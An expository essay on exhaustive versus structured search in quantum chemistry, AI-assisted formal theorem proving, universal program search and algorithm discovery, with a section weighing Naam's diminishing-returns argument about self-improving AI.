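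Neural networks can also represent the quantum state itself. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) applies one to a 76-orbital model of an iron-sulphur cluster. The network used about 1.6 million adjustable numbers and reached a lower, and therefore better, energy than a DMRG calculation with D = 10,000, which used over a billion.

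### Where the structure runs out

Most computer scientists believe that no method can find every ground state quickly, because the general problem is QMA-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose answer a quantum computer could check with the help of a suitable quantum state. Even quantum computers probably need exponential time in the worst case. As with protein folding, though, the worst case may have little in common with the molecules found in nature.

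Strongly correlated molecules are a more practical problem because several patterns have similar energies, and a calculation that starts from the wrong one may never reach the right one. Molecules with many unpaired electrons, such as iron-sulphur clusters, are the standard examples.

Simulating how electrons change over time is often harder still, since entanglement tends to build up. If it grows by one bit per time step, DMRG must double D at every step. Its work, which grows roughly as D³, then rises eightfold per step, or by a factor of about 10^18 after 20 steps. *Geometric inflation of deviations challenges neural quantum states* (2026) reports, from simulations of simple model magnets, that neural networks don't avoid the problem. Real molecules may be easier to simulate than these models. Lee and colleagues point out that heavy atoms often move almost classically, and that a molecule's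 surroundings can damp its quantum behaviour.

### The search for an exponential advantage

Quantum computers can store entangled states directly, which led many researchers to expect an exponential advantage over ordinary computers in chemistry. Lee and colleagues examined this expectation for ground-state energies. The advantage requires that ordinary methods take exponential time on typical molecules and that a quantum computer can easily prepare a good starting state.

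The starting state matters because the usual quantum method, phase estimation, measures the energy of the state it is given. Its probability of success equals the squared overlap between the starting state and the ground state. Lee and colleagues calculated the best squared overlap for simple starting states of iron-sulphur clusters. It fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10^-7 for the largest clusters, so a quantum computer would need about ten million attempts.

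They also tested a method that starts with an easy problem and slowly changes it into the real one. For a small model with two iron atoms, the estimated time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting problem. The time rose as the overlap fell, much as it does in unstructured quantum search. Choosing a good starting problem required knowledge of the chemistry, which also helps ordinary computers.

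Lee and colleagues found no evidence that classical methods need exponential time across typical chemistry. They didn't rule out an exponential quantum advantage for particular molecules or for other tasks. A smaller speedup could still be very useful.

### FeMoco

The best-known test case is the iron-molybdenum cofactor (FeMoco), a cluster central to the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. A 2016 study proposed a model with 54 orbitals as a target for quantum computers. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) argues that a model of this size will remain beyond even the most powerful ordinary computers for many years, because the computation required grows factorially with the model's size.

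A laptop had solved the original 54-orbital model in a few hours. Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026), a commentary by the chemist Garnet Chan, explains that the model's ground state had no unpaired electrons, so it lacked the feature that makes the real cluster difficult. Chan's group built a more realistic model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows about 4 × 10^35 occupation patterns.

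Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the energy of this larger model by turning the problem into a much smaller search. Each iron atom behaves like a small magnet, and three of the seven point against the rest, which can happen in 35 ways. Three iron atoms also carry an extra electron. There are 18 ways to choose them for each magnetic arrangement, and each extra electron has five orbitals to choose from. This gives

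$$35 \times 18 \times 5^3 = 78{,}750$$

starting configurations, or about 16 bits. The researchers ran a cheap calculation from each one, kept 840 of the results for a coupled cluster calculation, and ranked the survivors with more and more accurate methods. Only three configurations reached the final stage, and their energies were too close to separate.

The estimated error was about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, close to the 1 kilocalorie per mole that chemists call chemical accuracy. Earlier DMRG calculations had been off by about 63 kilocalories per mole. Much of the improvement came from letting electrons of opposite spin use different orbitals, which made the states less entangled. The energy estimate still depends on extrapolation, and its accuracy has not been proven. The best strict upper limit from DMRG was 8.76 kilocalories per mole higher.

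The new approach also made the problem easier for quantum computers. A starting state that fixed the direction of each magnet had an overlap of 0.45 with the best DMRG state, so a few attempts would be enough. That state mixes several exact states with nearly equal energies, but this doesn't matter if the goal is to calculate the energy to within 1 kilocalorie per mole.

A second classical result followed in November. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that the team won this supercomputing prize for solving the FeMoco problem with a program that ran at 1.456 billion billion operations a second.

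Quantum estimates have also improved. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that the estimated number of the most resource-intensive quantum operations has fallen from about 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^8. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 6,808 qubits with built-in protection against some errors could handle the 54-orbital model in 23.6 hours, not counting preparing the starting state. For the 76-orbital model, Zhai and colleagues cite a quantum estimate of 8.6 hours. They calculate that an ideally efficient run of their DMRG extrapolation on the Frontier supercomputer would take 46 seconds, but a run that didn't need extrapolation would take 22.9 hours.

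### What size fails to predict

*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each of seven systems, the hourly price at which using a quantum computer would cost the same as using an ordinary one. A higher price means the problem is relatively harder for ordinary computers.

| System | Orbitals | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|
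| Cluster with four iron atoms | 36 | about $170 |
| FeMoco | 76 | $721 to $12,114 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 100 | about $0.11 |
| Larger model of the catalyst | 150 | up to $1,388 |

The 100-orbital catalyst has vastly more patterns than the 36-orbital iron cluster, but its break-even price is about 1,500 times lower. Its electrons mostly follow one pattern, unlike the cluster's. Koh and colleagues assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would cost $7,000 an hour, the current price of a machine with only 36. Even at this optimistic price, ordinary computers were cheaper for every system except FeMoco, where the answer depends on how one extrapolates.

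The same study found serious errors in published results for much smaller problems. For one model of a drug-metabolizing enzyme, with only 23 orbitals, a published DMRG energy was too high by about 20 kilocalories per mole. Koh and colleagues reproduced the error. The calculation had settled into the wrong state and stopped improving, so it passed the usual convergence test. A calculation from a different starting point found the lower energy with a much smaller D. DMRG could easily represent the lower-energy state but had difficulty finding it from a bad starting point, and only a second method exposed the mistake.

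### Naam's argument about superintelligence

The writer Ramez Naam uses computational chemistry to argue that machine intelligence won't improve itself explosively. Computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemistry remains hard to simulate. Naam says that even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows as the square of the problem's size. If the difficulty of designing minds grows the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

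The scaling laws give Naam's point some support, but they vary too much to settle it. The table shows how much larger a problem each method could handle with a trillion times more computing power.

| Method | Growth in cost | Gain from a trillion times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every amplitude | 4^n for n orbitals | 20 more orbitals |
| CCSD(T) | seventh power | 52 times larger |
| Density functional theory | third power | 10,000 times larger |
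| Naam's fastest methods | second power | a million times larger |
| Local CCSD(T) | nearly linear | nearly a trillion times larger |

At least for molecules like carbon chains, the nearly linear scaling of local CCSD(T) contradicts Naam's claim about the fastest methods. Local CCSD(T) is also one of the more accurate methods.

The 70 per cent figure also conflicts with Naam's own example. It assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a mind with an intelligence of 1, but the team has already designed one with an intelligence of 2. If the required effort grows as the kth power of intelligence, and each generation gets the same amount of time, a mind of intelligence x can design one of intelligence

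$$2x^{1/k}.$$

With k = 2, the AI's successor has an intelligence of 2.83, and later generations approach a limit of 4. With k = 7, the limit is 2.24, while with k = 1, intelligence doubles every generation. Returns diminish whenever k is greater than 1, as Naam argues, but we can't use chemistry to determine k for designing minds.

A narrower version of the argument is harder to answer. Some designs, such as machines that would place individual atoms, may depend on energy differences that only computationally demanding methods can resolve, and greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for that computation. Better ideas can reduce it, as they did for FeMoco, but nobody knows by how much. A designer could also choose molecules that are easy to simulate, or use cruder calculations, as docking programs do, to pick candidates for the laboratory. Making a molecule and measuring its properties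 takes time and money, but doesn't require writing down 2^n amplitudes.

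## When can a mathematical proof be found without trying all proofs?

A computer can usually check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, whereas chemists may wait weeks for a molecule they want to test. Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language. The user states a theorem and writes a proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Searching for a proof therefore means searching through strings of symbols for one that the kernel accepts.

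Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 10,000 tokens is

$$(10^5)^{10{,}000} = 10^{50{,}000},$$

or about 166,000 bits. By comparison, Lloyd's count of all operations in the history of the universe is only 10^120. A provable theorem has many proofs, since one can rename variables or reorder steps, but nobody knows what fraction of the 10^50,000 texts they make up.

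### Gödel's letter

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how fast a machine could decide whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs on the hardest formula. If φ(n) grew only as kn or kn², for some constant k, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless.

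Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible. It would cut the number of steps from N to log N or (log N)², and he knew of other problems with savings that large. The guessing game has a similar saving, from 500 guesses to nine. For the 10^50,000 texts, (log₂ N)² is about 28 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run.

According to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014), the letter came to light around 1989 and contains what can be seen as the first statement of the P versus NP problem. Gödel's machine could exist only if P equals NP. Few experts expect that. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96 per cent, up one percentage point after AI models proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves that the number of steps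 must grow at least in proportion to n, but that limit still allows a machine as fast as the one Gödel imagined.

φ(n) also depends on the hardest formula of each length, which may be one that no mathematician cares about. Programs can find many interesting proofs without settling Gödel's question.

### Lemmas and guidance

Mathematicians break long proofs into lemmas, smaller results that they can prove and check separately. Suppose a program writes a proof token by token, each token is acceptable with the same probability, and one bad token ruins the attempt. The table compares writing a 10,000-token proof in one go with writing it as 100 lemmas of 100 tokens each.

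| Chance that a token is acceptable | Average attempts at the whole proof | Average attempts at lemmas, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (blind guessing) | 10^50,000 | 10^502 |
| 99% | 4 × 10^43 | 273 |
| 99.9% | 22,000 | 111 |

In this example, the search is easy only with both lemmas and a good writer. Splitting the proof into lemmas doesn't make a blind search feasible, and a writer that is right 99 per cent of the time can't produce the whole proof in one attempt. However, the example assumes that somebody has already chosen the right 100 lemmas, which is often the hardest part.

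Some programs search for the lemmas too. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps left blank. A language model revises the sketches, a second program tries to fill individual blanks, and the system stores each result so that no blank needs solving twice. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a team of AI agents that share a growing network of verified facts. Using GPT-5.5, Danus solved a combinatorics problem in about five days, while GPT-5.5 Pro working alone found no solution. Liu helped build Danus and chose the example.

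Lean also rejects an invalid step at once, so the program can skip every proof that begins with the same steps. But Lean doesn't check whether a valid step is useful, so the program has to estimate that.

Unlike a wrong AES key, a failed proof attempt can help decide what to try next. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses its failures to estimate whether another attempt at a lemma is worth the cost or whether it should try a different set of lemmas. This cut costs by 28.2 per cent on average without solving fewer problems.

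### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies the methods of AlphaZero to Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its search:

1. A neural network reads the current goal, suggests tactics (commands that each carry out a step of the proof) and estimates how many steps remain.
2. The program tries the suggestions in Lean, which either rejects a tactic or returns the goals that are left.
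3. If a tactic splits the goal, for instance from "P and Q" into P and Q, the program searches for a proof of each part separately and needs both.
4. The program returns to the most promising unfinished goal and repeats the process until none is left.

When a prover splits a goal into two parts and searches for each proof separately, the search times add instead of multiplying. AlphaProof measures a proof by its longest branch, which favors splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty.

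AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. For the main training stage, another model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them. After training, it could solve about 30 per cent of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 passes through its search tree. Earlier versions couldn't match this even with far more search.

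The table shows how its results improved with more computing per problem on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

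Searching 360 times longer, from two minutes to 12 hours, raised the IMO score by only about 10 percentage points. The extra training in the last two rows uses analogy: AlphaProof generates simpler, more general or otherwise altered versions of the problem, trains on them and returns to the original. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, taking two to three days on each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. It also did poorly in combinatorics on past IMO problems, solving 20.3 per cent compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory.

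### What a proof costs now

Newer provers often use a general language model that writes Lean code, reads the error messages and tries again. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, using an openly available model with no special training in proofs, proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. Solutions to most Putnam problems are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

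Across eight sets of mathematical and programming problems, the system called the model an average of about 55 times per solved problem. The model processed about eight million tokens per solved problem, but 97 per cent of these were reread earlier text, and only about 100,000 were new reasoning. On average, then, the system succeeded after at most a few hundred trials, far fewer than 10^50,000.

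The first run solved 83.4 per cent of the problems, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2 per cent. On 24 olympiad and recent Putnam problems, the number solved rose from five to 22. Saved work can be valuable in proof search because a lemma proved in one attempt remains valid in later ones.

Other theorems cost much more to prove. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports proofs of ten out of 23 theorems in the FormalQualBench benchmark, at an average of $118.35 and about two hours each. This average excludes the 13 failures. *h1* (2026) also excludes failures from its reported costs, and warns that such figures cover only successful searches, not the total cost.

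### The theorems of late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

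At ten tokens a line, the nominal search size for a text this long is about 10^850,000,000. The amount of computing used to find the proof does not appear to be public. But even if Alpöge and Claude had tested one candidate for every hash the Bitcoin network computes in a year, they would have tested only about 3 × 10^28, so the effective search size must have been a negligible fraction of the nominal size.

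The structure of the subject helped. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started with a simpler kind of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end.

The proof's length doesn't rule out a shorter one. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are checking a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI. If it is correct, the theorem has a far shorter proof.

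Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are topologically the same if their points can be matched one-to-one in a way that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such matching is also free of corners and other abrupt changes in both directions. The conjecture stated that any space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, but the proof must show that none of the infinitely many continuous matchings between that space and the sphere is smooth in both directions.

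Mathematicians can rule out every smooth correspondence between two spaces at once with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. If the quantity differs, no smooth correspondence exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof uses one invariant and the main paper another. The main paper's invariant comes from an existing research programme, so the model did not have to invent the approach from nothing. Morrison (2026) says in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with two other mathematicians.

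Sometimes the search is for an object rather than an argument. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. A computer can check a grid of that size in an instant, but there are 2^446,224 of them. Liu reports that Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude's help, found Hadamard matrices of this size and of the other 11 sizes below 2,000 for which none was known.

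### Finding a proof and formalising one

Translating a known proof into Lean differs from discovering one because the main lemmas and their order are already known. The program has to fill many small gaps rather than find the overall argument. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions, Gauss started from a detailed plan that people had written for the formalization, and for 24 it worked from the original paper.

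Such projects show that programs can fill a very large number of small gaps, but they are weak evidence about how hard it is to find new proofs. One system can also find a proof while another fills in its gaps. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument for an open problem and another system, Aristotle, turned it into a Lean proof.

Formalising a proof can still be difficult. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers in about 27,000 lines, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. In the Poincaré case, the lasagna argument has no Lean proof yet, and Morrison is inviting others to help formalise it.

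### When proof search becomes key search

Some theorems are as hard to prove as a key is to find. One example is the statement that some 128-bit AES key encrypts two given message blocks as two given ciphertext blocks. If the statement is true, it has a short proof, which gives the key and works through the encryption. This proof is quick to check, but finding it means finding the key. A machine as fast as Gödel's could break AES by searching for such proofs, provided the constant k was not too large.

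Other theorems have no short proof, at least in a particular proof system. Resolution, a simple system that many automatic solvers rely on, combines two statements into a new one. For example, it combines "A or B" and "not A, or C" into "B or C". To prove that a set of statements can't all be true, one keeps combining statements until a contradiction appears.

In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes. There are about 6 × 10^45 ways to assign 31 pigeons to 30 holes, but a one-line counting argument rules them all out, because 31 pigeons would need 31 holes. The difficulty comes from the proof system, since resolution has no efficient way to count. A system that can add up inequalities has a short proof.

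Random formulas are more like keys. Take 1,000 true-or-false variables and 6,000 random conditions, each ruling out one of the eight possible settings of three variables. The expected number of settings that satisfy every condition is

$$2^{1000} \times (7/8)^{6000} \approx 10^{-47},$$

so there is almost certainly none. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that resolution almost always needs exponentially many steps to show that such a formula has no solution. Any small group of the conditions is almost always consistent, so a solver that examines a few at a time finds nothing wrong. A random formula also has no obvious counterpart to counting pigeons.

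This result applies only to resolution. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis handles formulas of this kind, and Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which is still nearly exponential. For large enough n, that running time is too short to write out even the shortest resolution proof for a random formula, so the algorithm can't work by constructing resolution proofs.

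Some short statements need enormous proofs even in systems strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, gives the example "this system has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer". Proving this within the system takes roughly n symbols, give or take a comparatively small factor. If n is 10^130, the statement is still short, because the number takes only a few characters to write, but its shortest proof has more than 10^120 symbols. Writing it down would take more operations than the universe could have performed in its whole history.

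A stronger system helps here too, because anyone who accepts as an axiom that the first system is consistent can prove the statement in a line or two. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of arithmetic can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function of their length. A mathematician facing an impractically long proof may therefore do better to look for a new axiom than to search faster. In his letter, Gödel left the choice of axioms to people.

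### The theorems that nobody proved

The successes of 2026 are a biased sample, since they include only theorems with proofs that somebody could find. Competition problems are an extreme case, because the organisers choose only problems they can solve. Eureka's instructions even told the model that each statement was provable.

The record on open problems is more informative when it includes failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Liu describes as 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. This suggests a success rate of roughly 9 per cent, although a family may cover more than one problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking time on average. The remaining problems may have only very long proofs, or short proofs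 that are hard to find, or the model may have missed easy ones.

Other success rates need similar care. Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems listed as open had 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that these included answers already in the literature, and that nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

A long record of failure is also weak evidence that a problem lacks structure. The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved for 167 years. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. He also reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. The P versus NP problem was still open on 24 November, and Aaronson wouldn't guess whether a proof would take a day or a year.

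## How are useful programs found among exponentially many?

A computer can test a program by running it, much as Lean's kernel tests a proof, but a wrong program may run forever. A search that waits for each candidate to finish gets stuck on the first endless loop, and no general method can detect every endless loop in advance. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that avoids this problem and is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be.

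### Running every program at once

Levin's universal search gives every program a share of the computer's time, and halves the share for each extra bit of length. Piepenbrock (2020) describes a version that works in phases:

1. In phase i, the computer runs each program of length l for 2^i × 2^-l steps. In phase 5, a 1-bit program gets 16 steps and a 5-bit program gets one.
2. If a program produces an answer, the computer checks it and stops if it is right.
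3. Otherwise, the next phase doubles every program's time and admits programs that are one bit longer.

In the code that the method uses, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps. A program that has L bits and needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the first phase where 2^i is at least

$$2^L \times t.$$

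All the phases so far add up to at most four times this number. The table leaves out the factor of four and assumes that the program needs a million steps and that the computer performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 10^18 | 35 years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10^66 | 5 × 10^49 years |

A 200-bit program is only 25 eight-bit characters long, but finding it this way would take about 10^25 times as many steps as there are bit erasures in a year's Landauer budget.

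The method is nevertheless optimal up to a constant factor, because 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If some 200-bit program solves problems of size n in n³ steps, universal search takes at most a constant times n³, plus the time needed to check the answers. If P equals NP, it already finds proofs quickly, in Gödel's sense, for formulas that have them. But the constant could be 2^200 or far more. *Searching for Bobby Fisher* derives the same result and calls the factor a "huge multiplicative constant".

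Universal search can't do much worse than exhaustive search on an AES-128 key, since one of the programs it runs prints the key. That program's length is 128 bits plus a fixed overhead. A cleverer attack would produce the key sooner only if its program were very short. A 100-bit program, for example, would have to finish in fewer than 2^28 steps.

### Making the constant smaller

The constant depends on the language the programs are written in. Suppose the 200-bit program contains a 150-bit routine that the computer has already found for another task. If a 10-bit code can call the routine, only 60 bits remain to find, and the constant falls from 2^200 to 2^60.

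The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of universal search that reuses earlier programs in this way. After training on a simpler task, it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks, whose shortest solution has more than a billion moves. It had found a short opening sequence that made useful instructions more likely in the rest of the program. This sped up the search about 1,000 times, which is equivalent to shortening the unknown program by only ten bits.

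Superoptimisers search for the fastest or shortest machine code that does the same job as an existing piece of code. Massalin's original, from 1987, tried sequences of instructions in order of length and used a few test inputs to discard nearly all of them quickly. It found a branch-free, four-instruction routine for computing whether a number is positive, negative or zero. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10^8 sequences of four but 10^24 sequences of twelve, so this kind of search works only for small fragments.

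Language models shorten the code for whole programs. Universal search works with any set of shares that add up to at most 1, so the computer can give each program p a share equal to the probability P(p) that a language model assigns to it. The search then takes about t/P(p) steps, as if the program were −log₂ P(p) bits long. Choosing 300 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives any particular program a code of about 4,980 bits. If a model instead gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, the whole program has a probability of about 2 × 10^-7 and a code of about 22 bits.

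*A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) measured such probabilities for Llama 3.1, an open language model, on snippets of *Hamlet*. The five or so most likely tokens at each point usually had probabilities of at least 10^-2, often close to 1. Most other tokens had probabilities between 10^-10 and 10^-2. A token with a probability of 10^-10 adds 33 bits to the search, twice as many as if tokens were chosen blindly, so a program with three such tokens is out of practical reach even if the rest is routine. A model therefore makes some unusual programs harder to find, although it makes ordinary ones much easier to find.

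### One success in 1/q samples

In practice, programmers ask the model for a program, test it and ask again, rather than running every program for a share of the time. As with molecules tested at random, this takes 1/q tries on average, where q is now the total probability of the correct programs. The 22-bit program would take about five million samples if it were the only correct one, but about 5,000 if it were one of a thousand equally likely correct programs. The chance of at least one success in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

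*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures how the share of problems solved grows with the number of samples. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives similar figures for GPT-5 on very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved with one sample | Solved with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Real software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
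| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| GPT-5 | FrontierMath | 29% | 46% (32) |

These curves rise much more slowly than the formula would predict if all problems were equally hard. If q were 0.159 for every software fault, 250 samples would miss a given fault about once in 10^19 times, but DeepSeek's model missed 44 per cent of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the formula holds on each problem separately, but q varies enormously between problems, so the problems still unsolved after many samples are mostly those with a tiny q. If the density of problems near q = 0 follows q^(b−1), the unsolved share falls only as k^-b. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that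 halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, or eight times as many if b is 1/3. A problem with q = 0 stays unsolved however many samples are drawn.

A wrong program suggests that q is low and that the next sample will probably fail too, whereas each wrong key slightly raises the chance that the next one is right, because one fewer remains. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone with many problems and a limited budget should attempt each problem once before returning to the unsolved ones.

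A better model can solve problems that more sampling from a weaker model can't. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50 per cent on FrontierMath by repeated sampling. By September 2026, newer models had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But training can narrow a search too much. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes how training on worked solutions often improves a model's first attempt but reduces the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Such training moves probability towards familiar solutions and away from others.

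Repeated sampling also needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98.44 per cent within 10,000 samples. But when Brown and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to judge answers, at most 41.41 per cent were correct. Software tests are more reliable but can miss errors. In an example from Meir and colleagues, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are close in value. A model's version compares only neighbouring numbers but still passes three of the four tests. It fails the fourth because the two close numbers are not next to each other in the list. Without that test, the search would have stopped at a wrong program.

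### Searching with a score

Repeated sampling discards failed programs, although a program that passes three of four tests may need only a small correction. Evolutionary search keeps the better failed programs and uses a language model to improve them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch did this in 2023 with functions of 10 to 20 lines. Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch as the first demonstration that language models could help discover new, provably correct results on an open scientific problem.

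Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines at a time. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. The user supplies a crude working program and a second program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with earlier attempts and their scores.
3. The model proposes edits.
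4. The scoring program tests the result, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database.

FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It often evolved a program to search for a construction instead of evolving the construction directly.

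People provide much of the guidance for the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also needs a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out problems that require manual experiments.

This kind of program search doesn't depend on Google's own software. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

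### Faster matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is the best-studied case of a search for a faster algorithm. The usual method multiplies two n × n matrices using n³ multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Doubling n therefore takes seven times as many multiplications, and the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

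Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Such a method has 2,304 coefficients, which specify what to multiply and how to combine the results. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1,099 candidates. AlphaEvolve improved a program that adjusts all the coefficients together to reduce the error, rather than trying candidates one by one. When the 48-multiplication method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger n × n matrices, the number of operations grows as about n^2.79, but mathematicians already had methods with an exponent below 2.372.

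Those methods came from a technique that treats lowering the exponent, ω, as an optimization problem in which every valid solution proves an upper limit on ω. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues expanded this problem from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to nearly seven million in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), and lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60 per cent of the gain came from standard machine-learning methods, and the rest from AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimization program. In August 2026, they wrote that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas.

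OpenAI's AI-generated proofs supplied such ideas within two months. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proofs lowered the limit to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4 on 2 October. The total drop was about 750 times the August drop.

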